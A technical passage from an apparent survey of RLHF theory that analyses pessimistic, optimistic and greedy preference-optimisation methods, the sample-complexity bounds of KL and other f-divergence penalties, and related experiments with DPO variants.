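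A standard minimax theorem justifies the swap if the reward class is convex, because the game is concave in the policy and, under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, $L(r)$ is convex in the reward. Without convexity, the swap can remove the pessimism. Suppose there are no comparisons between A and B, and the class contains only two rewards, one that is higher for A by 2 and one that is higher for B by 2. With a uniform reference and a uniform $\mu$, the pessimistic policy picks each response half the time. After the swap, at $\beta = 1$, the learner settles on one of the two rewards and picks the response with the higher reward 88% of the time. If it settles on the wrong reward, the policy's expected reward is 0.76 lower than the reference's. A convex class would also contain the average of the two rewards, which is equal for A and B and leads to the pessimistic policy.

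When the swap is valid, the earlier SPAC calculation still applies, because the KL penalty depends only on the policy and cancels when rewards are compared. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the loss in $J_\beta$ against a target with coverage coefficient $C$ is at most of order $C\kappa\sqrt{b/N}$, where $b = \log(M/\delta)$ for $M$ candidate rewards. As before, that choice of $\lambda$ depends on $C$, which is unknown.

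An optimistic learner maximises over both the policy and the reward, with $\lambda L(r)$ subtracted. Two maximisations can always change places, so this case needs no convexity. The same algebra gives

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\lambda L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[\log\pi(y \mid x)]\Big\}.$$

Only the sign has changed. The learner now lowers the probability of responses from $\mu$, which shifts probability to responses whose quality is less certain. In the two-response case, the term cancels one of A's wins, so if A has won three comparisons out of four, the learner picks C a third of the time instead of a quarter.

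Xie and colleagues introduced Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), an online method of this kind, in 2024. Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO), published by Cen and colleagues the same year, covers both the online and offline settings by changing the sign of its value term.

The regret bound for optimism also carries over. Suppose that in each round the annotator compares a response from the current policy with one from $\mu$. If the class contains the true reward, the learner minimises the loss exactly, and $\lambda$ is well chosen, then the sum-of-widths argument shows that the trained policy has regularised regret of order $\kappa\sqrt{d\,b\,T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is an eluder dimension. The added term therefore simplifies the optimisation but does not improve the rate or remove the factor $\kappa$.

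### The earlier treatment with confidence bounds

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues analysed the regularised objective for rewards that are linear in $d$ known features, using explicit measures of uncertainty. They give two ways to be pessimistic in the offline setting.

The first subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty in the policy's average features, and its guarantee has the same form as the one Zhu and colleagues prove without the KL term. The second subtracts a penalty $\Gamma(x,y)$ from the estimated reward of each response separately, which gives a weaker bound. For example, if a policy chooses each of two responses half the time, and their features deviate from the reference in opposite directions, the deviations cancel in the first penalty but not in the second.

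The second method is easier to use, because it only changes the reward and leaves the formula for the optimal policy intact. In DPO, it amounts to adding a margin to each comparison:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \Gamma(x,y^+) - \Gamma(x,y^-)\right).$$

If the preferred response is the more uncertain of the two, the margin is positive, so the loss is already fairly small and training raises that response's probability by less.

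In the online setting, the learner uses two policies. The first is the regularised optimum for the best-fitting reward. The second explores by maximising the uncertainty about the difference between the two, and its distance from the first is limited by this uncertainty. With batches of about $d\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, at least one policy produced during learning is within $\epsilon$ of the regularised optimum after about $d^2\kappa^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons in total, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem doesn't show which policy this is, so the learner has to select one using a validation set.

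Xiong and colleagues say that estimating uncertainty for neural networks is still an open problem, and their experiments use simpler substitutes. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model with $\beta = 0.1$ and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model to label the comparisons. Offline DPO used about 77,000 comparisons. An iterative version started with 25,000 and collected another 52,000 over three rounds, comparing new responses as the policy improved.

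| Method | Reward on familiar prompts | Reward on prompts from another dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Staged sampling with a learned reward | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO with new feedback | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The third method collected no new feedback. It trained a reward model on the fixed data and used it to label fresh responses, drawn in stages as described above. On familiar prompts, it achieved about 85% of the iterative method's gain over DPO, so most of that gain didn't depend on new feedback.

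A larger test on a 7-billion-parameter model explored by taking the best of eight responses. After three rounds, the model won 30.5% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4, but only 24.2% after correcting for answer length. A stronger reward model and a better set of prompts raised the corrected figure to 34.8%.

### Why the plain estimate can be enough

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that, with the KL penalty and suitable data, a learner can simply fit the reward by maximum likelihood and use the optimal policy for the fitted reward. This greedy choice can fail without regularisation.

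Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, and so is its average $Z_r$. Every candidate for the optimal policy therefore satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le e^{1/\beta}.$$

A dataset that covers the reference policy also covers all of these candidate policies, up to a constant factor. In online learning, every policy the learner might play continues to sample every response the reference policy can produce, so the learner explores without a separate exploration mechanism.

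The penalty also makes the loss from small errors in the reward much smaller. By the identity for the objective, the loss from using a fitted reward $\hat r$ is exactly $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\hat r} \,\|\, \pi_{r^*})$. The paper bounds this by the average of $(\hat r - r^*)^2/\beta$ under a policy between $\pi_{\hat r}$ and $\pi_{r^*}$. For example, take two responses with a uniform reference, $\beta = 1$ and a true difference in reward of 0.5. The loss is 0.0012 if the estimated difference is 0.6 and 0.0045 if it is 0.7, so doubling the error nearly quadruples the loss. Without the penalty, a small error either changes nothing or switches the policy to the wrong response, which loses the whole difference in reward.

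The mean squared error of the fitted reward shrinks like $1/N$, so the loss does too. Halving it takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many. For a finite class of $M$ rewards, the offline theorem guarantees a loss of at most $\epsilon$ if

$$N \ge \frac{6\,e^{1+2/\beta}\,C\log(M/\delta)}{\beta\,\epsilon}.$$

Here $C$ is the largest ratio between the probability of a pair of responses under the reference and under the data.

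The factor $e^{2/\beta}$ grows very quickly as the penalty weakens. The table gives the number of comparisons for $\epsilon = 0.01$, a thousand candidate rewards, $\delta = 0.05$ and data drawn from the reference policy. It also gives the maximum amount by which the untrained reference policy can fall short of the regularised optimum.

| $\beta$ | Largest density ratio | Largest shortfall of the reference | Comparisons required |
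| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.12 | 120,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.24 | 1.8 million |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.48 | 1.8 billion |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.67 | 78 trillion |

The bound is practical only when there is little to gain from training. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight used in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the bound is useless if rewards span the full range from 0 to 1. The paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

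The guarantee also depends on the coverage condition. In the earlier example where the greedy policy failed, annotators saw one of the four responses only once and another never. If the reference policy can produce all four, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The penalty limits how far a policy can move towards an overrated response, but it doesn't make up for missing data.

In the online version, each comparison is between a response from the current greedy policy and one from the reference. The regret is at most of order

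$$e^{1/\beta}\,d\log(MT/\delta),$$

where $d$ is again an eluder dimension. The logarithm appears because the loss in episode $t$ is roughly proportional to $1/t$, and these losses add up to about $\log T$. Going from 10,000 episodes to a million multiplies $\sqrt T$ by 10 but $\log T$ by only 1.5. For neural networks, though, $d$ can be as large as in the unregularised bounds.

The same approach works for general preference functions, which allow cycles. The objective becomes a game between two policies, each with its own KL penalty. The equilibrium policy again has an exponential formula, but a response's reward is replaced by its probability of beating the equilibrium policy. The earlier guarantees for this game needed on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, while the greedy method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$. But the constant is much worse, because the offline bound contains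 $e^{8/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.5$, with the other numbers as in the table, the bound requires 2.3 trillion comparisons instead of 1.8 million.

The paper's experiments use small simulated problems with six possible responses and $\beta = 1$, and no language model. The greedy method had slightly higher regret than the optimistic ones. This is weak evidence about how the methods compare in practice, because in theory the greedy method's disadvantage should be smallest at $\beta = 1$.

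### Other penalties

The KL divergence is an $f$-divergence, a penalty that averages a convex function $f$ of the density ratio $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from the reference policy. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi et al., 2026) proves regret bounds for much of this family. The optimal policy satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta f'(\rho) + c(x)$, where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so a DPO-style loss can use $f'(\rho)$ in place of $\log\rho$.

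Their first algorithm adds an optimistic bonus to the fitted reward and compares responses from the current and previous policies. Its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{C_f}{\beta}\,d\log(MT/\delta),$$

where $C_f$ depends on the penalty. It is the largest value of $1/(\rho f''(\rho))$ over the density ratios that can occur.

| Penalty | Replacement for $\log\rho$ in the DPO loss | $1/(\rho f''(\rho))$ |
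| --- | --- | --- |
| KL | $\log\rho$ | $1$ |
| KL plus chi-squared | $\log\rho + 2\rho$ | $1/(1+2\rho)$ |
| Jensen-Shannon | $\log\rho - \log(1+\rho)$ | $1+\rho$ |
| Forward KL | $-1/\rho$ | $\rho$ |

For the usual KL penalty, $C_f = 1$ and the bound grows only like $1/\beta$. The exponential factor in the greedy bound therefore comes from doing without optimism. Optimism takes more computation, though, because the bonus requires a search over reward functions in every round. Wu and colleagues give a second algorithm that avoids this search by using the derivative of $f$ to guide exploration. Its policy's shortfall shrinks like $1/T$.

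The $\log T$ rate can be misleading for some penalties because $C_f$ may be very large. One example is forward KL, which swaps the two policies in the divergence. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, and all others have a reward of 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy under forward KL gives this response 90% of the time, so its density ratio, and therefore $C_f$, is at least about 900,000.

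Adding a chi-squared term has the opposite effect. The chi-squared divergence is the average of $(\rho-1)^2$ under the reference policy, so it heavily penalises large ratios. Suppose a reward model overrates a thousand responses by 1, and each has a reference probability of one in a million. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy for this reward model produces one of them 96% of the time with the KL penalty alone, but 0.5% of the time with the KL and chi-squared penalties combined.

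Huang and colleagues proposed the mixed penalty in 2024 to prevent this kind of over-optimisation. A calculation with the chi-squared part alone shows why it provides pessimism without an added term. Suppose the comparisons come from the reference, and let $e$ be the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward on such pairs. Write $D(\pi) = 1 + \chi^2(\pi)$, which is the average of $\rho^2$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, errors in the fitted reward can distort the value of $\pi$ by at most $e\sqrt{D(\pi)}$, once constants cancel. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the fitted reward minus $\beta D(\pi)$, then

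$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le e\sqrt{D(\pi_{\text{tar}})} + \beta D(\pi_{\text{tar}}) + \Big[e\sqrt{D(\hat\pi)} - \beta D(\hat\pi)\Big].$$

The bracket contains the overestimate that ruins an unregularised greedy policy, but the penalty keeps the bracket to at most $e^2/(4\beta)$. With $\beta = e/(2\sqrt{D(\pi_{\text{tar}})})$, the whole bound is $2e\sqrt{D(\pi_{\text{tar}})}$. This bounds the loss in true reward, with no penalty included, and the data need to cover only the target policy. For the policy that returns the best of 16 draws from the reference, $D$ is at most 16 and the loss is at most $8e$. The learner doesn't have to swap a maximum and a minimum, so the reward class needn't be convex. But the right $\beta$ depends on the target's coverage, which the learner usually doesn't know.

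Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, likewise describe single-policy coverage as the advantage that Huang and colleagues established for chi-squared over KL. They also prove that the fast online rates do not require a KL penalty. A strongly convex penalty is enough, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

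Their preference model gives each response a vector of $d$ known features $\phi$ and sets

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\phi(y_1)^\top\Theta\,\phi(y_2)\right), \qquad \Theta^\top = -\Theta.$$

The condition on the unknown matrix $\Theta$ makes the two probabilities for a pair add up to 1. The model can represent cyclic preferences. For example, if three responses have unit feature vectors 120 degrees apart in the plane, and the off-diagonal entries of $\Theta$ are 0.8 and −0.8, each response beats the next with probability 2/3, as with the three annotators described earlier.

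For the greedy method, they bound the regret in the regularised game, up to constants and factors of $\kappa$, by the smaller of

$$\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d^2\sqrt{\frac{T}{C_{\min}}}\,\log T.$$

Neither bound grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, and the second doesn't depend on $\beta$. But the theorem assumes an exploration policy whose responses vary in every feature direction. $C_{\min}$ measures the variation in the direction where it is smallest and is at most $1/d$. With ten features, $C_{\min} = 1/10$ and $\beta = 1$, both bounds exceed $T$ for roughly the first 20 million comparisons, ignoring constants.

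When $\Theta$ has low rank $2r$, an algorithm that explores first and then commits to one policy has regret of order $\sqrt{rT/\beta}/C_{\min}^2$. This has no separate factor of $d$, although $1/C_{\min}^2$ is at least $d^2$.

Lee and colleagues also give the constant in the earlier greedy bound for general preferences as $e^{9/\beta}$, but the constant in the theorem itself is $e^{1/\beta}$. The two differ by a factor of about 9 million at $\beta = 0.5$. The larger value is plausible because the offline bound for the same setting contains $e^{8/\beta}$.

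### From the regularised optimum to the true reward

Apart from the chi-squared calculation, these guarantees measure loss against the best policy for a penalised objective. For a target policy judged by reward alone,

$$J(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \big[\text{regularised loss of } \hat\pi\big] + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{tar}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

More data reduces only the first term. For the policy that picks the best of 16 draws from the reference, the divergence is at most $\log 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.8$, so keeping the second term below 0.1 requires $\beta$ below about 0.055. The factor $e^{2/\beta}$ in the greedy bound then exceeds $10^{15}$.

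Optimistic algorithms have guarantees that degrade less when $\beta$ is small. Let $K$ be the target policy's KL divergence from the reference. With the KL penalty, the total shortfall in reward over $T$ episodes is at most of order $d\log(MT/\delta)/\beta + \beta KT$. The best choice of $\beta$ makes this $\sqrt{dKT\log(MT/\delta)}$, the familiar $\sqrt T$ rate. The $\log T$ bounds therefore don't contradict the known lower bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for ordinary reward. They grow more slowly with $T$ because a fixed penalty makes the problem easier. The regularised loss is the right measure if a developer values closeness to the reference for its own sake, but otherwise part of the improvement comes from measuring a different loss.

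### Random transitions

The inverted formula holds for whole trajectories only if the transitions are deterministic. Let $V_h(s)$ be the best regularised value from state $s$ at step $h$. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid s_h)} = r(\tau) - V_1(s_1) - \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big(V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})]\Big),$$

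for rewards that add up over the steps. The final sum measures luck. When a model writes text, each token determines the next state and the sum is zero. When a robot slips on a wet floor, the annotator sees a worse outcome although the robot chose its actions well. The DPO loss has no term for luck and would count the slip as evidence against those actions.

The greedy and f-divergence theorems avoid this difficulty by treating a complete response as one action. This covers a single answer to a prompt, but not a conversation in which the user's replies are unpredictable. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* lists multi-step problems as future work.

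### Minimising the policy loss

All the policy losses in this section are, or can be, convex functions of suitable rewards, but none is generally convex in the weights of a neural network. The one-weight network from earlier shows the problems this can cause. Its rewards for the responses X, Y and Z are 0, $|w|$ and $\max(0, 2w)$, and Y beat X in 70 of 100 comparisons. Suppose the policies are the regularised optima for these rewards, with a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, and the loss also includes the supervised term for X, with the same weight as one comparison.

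The combined loss is lowest near $w = -0.82$, where the policy picks Z about 23% of the time. But it has a second, higher minimum near $w = 0.78$, where the policy picks Z about 60% of the time. Gradient descent from any positive weight ends at this second minimum, because the loss rises steeply towards $w = 0$. The added term has the right global minimum in this example, but the optimiser may not reach it.

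The guarantees are better for linear rewards. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) study gradient ascent on the KL-regularised objective when the learner observes rewards directly. They prove that if the prompts cover the features well enough, all points where the gradient is zero have the same objective value, so the algorithm can't stop at a worse one. After $k$ gradient steps on $n$ prompts, the loss is at most of order $k^{-1/4} + n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many steps. The proof relies on a reward that is linear in fixed features and a policy of the matching exponential form.
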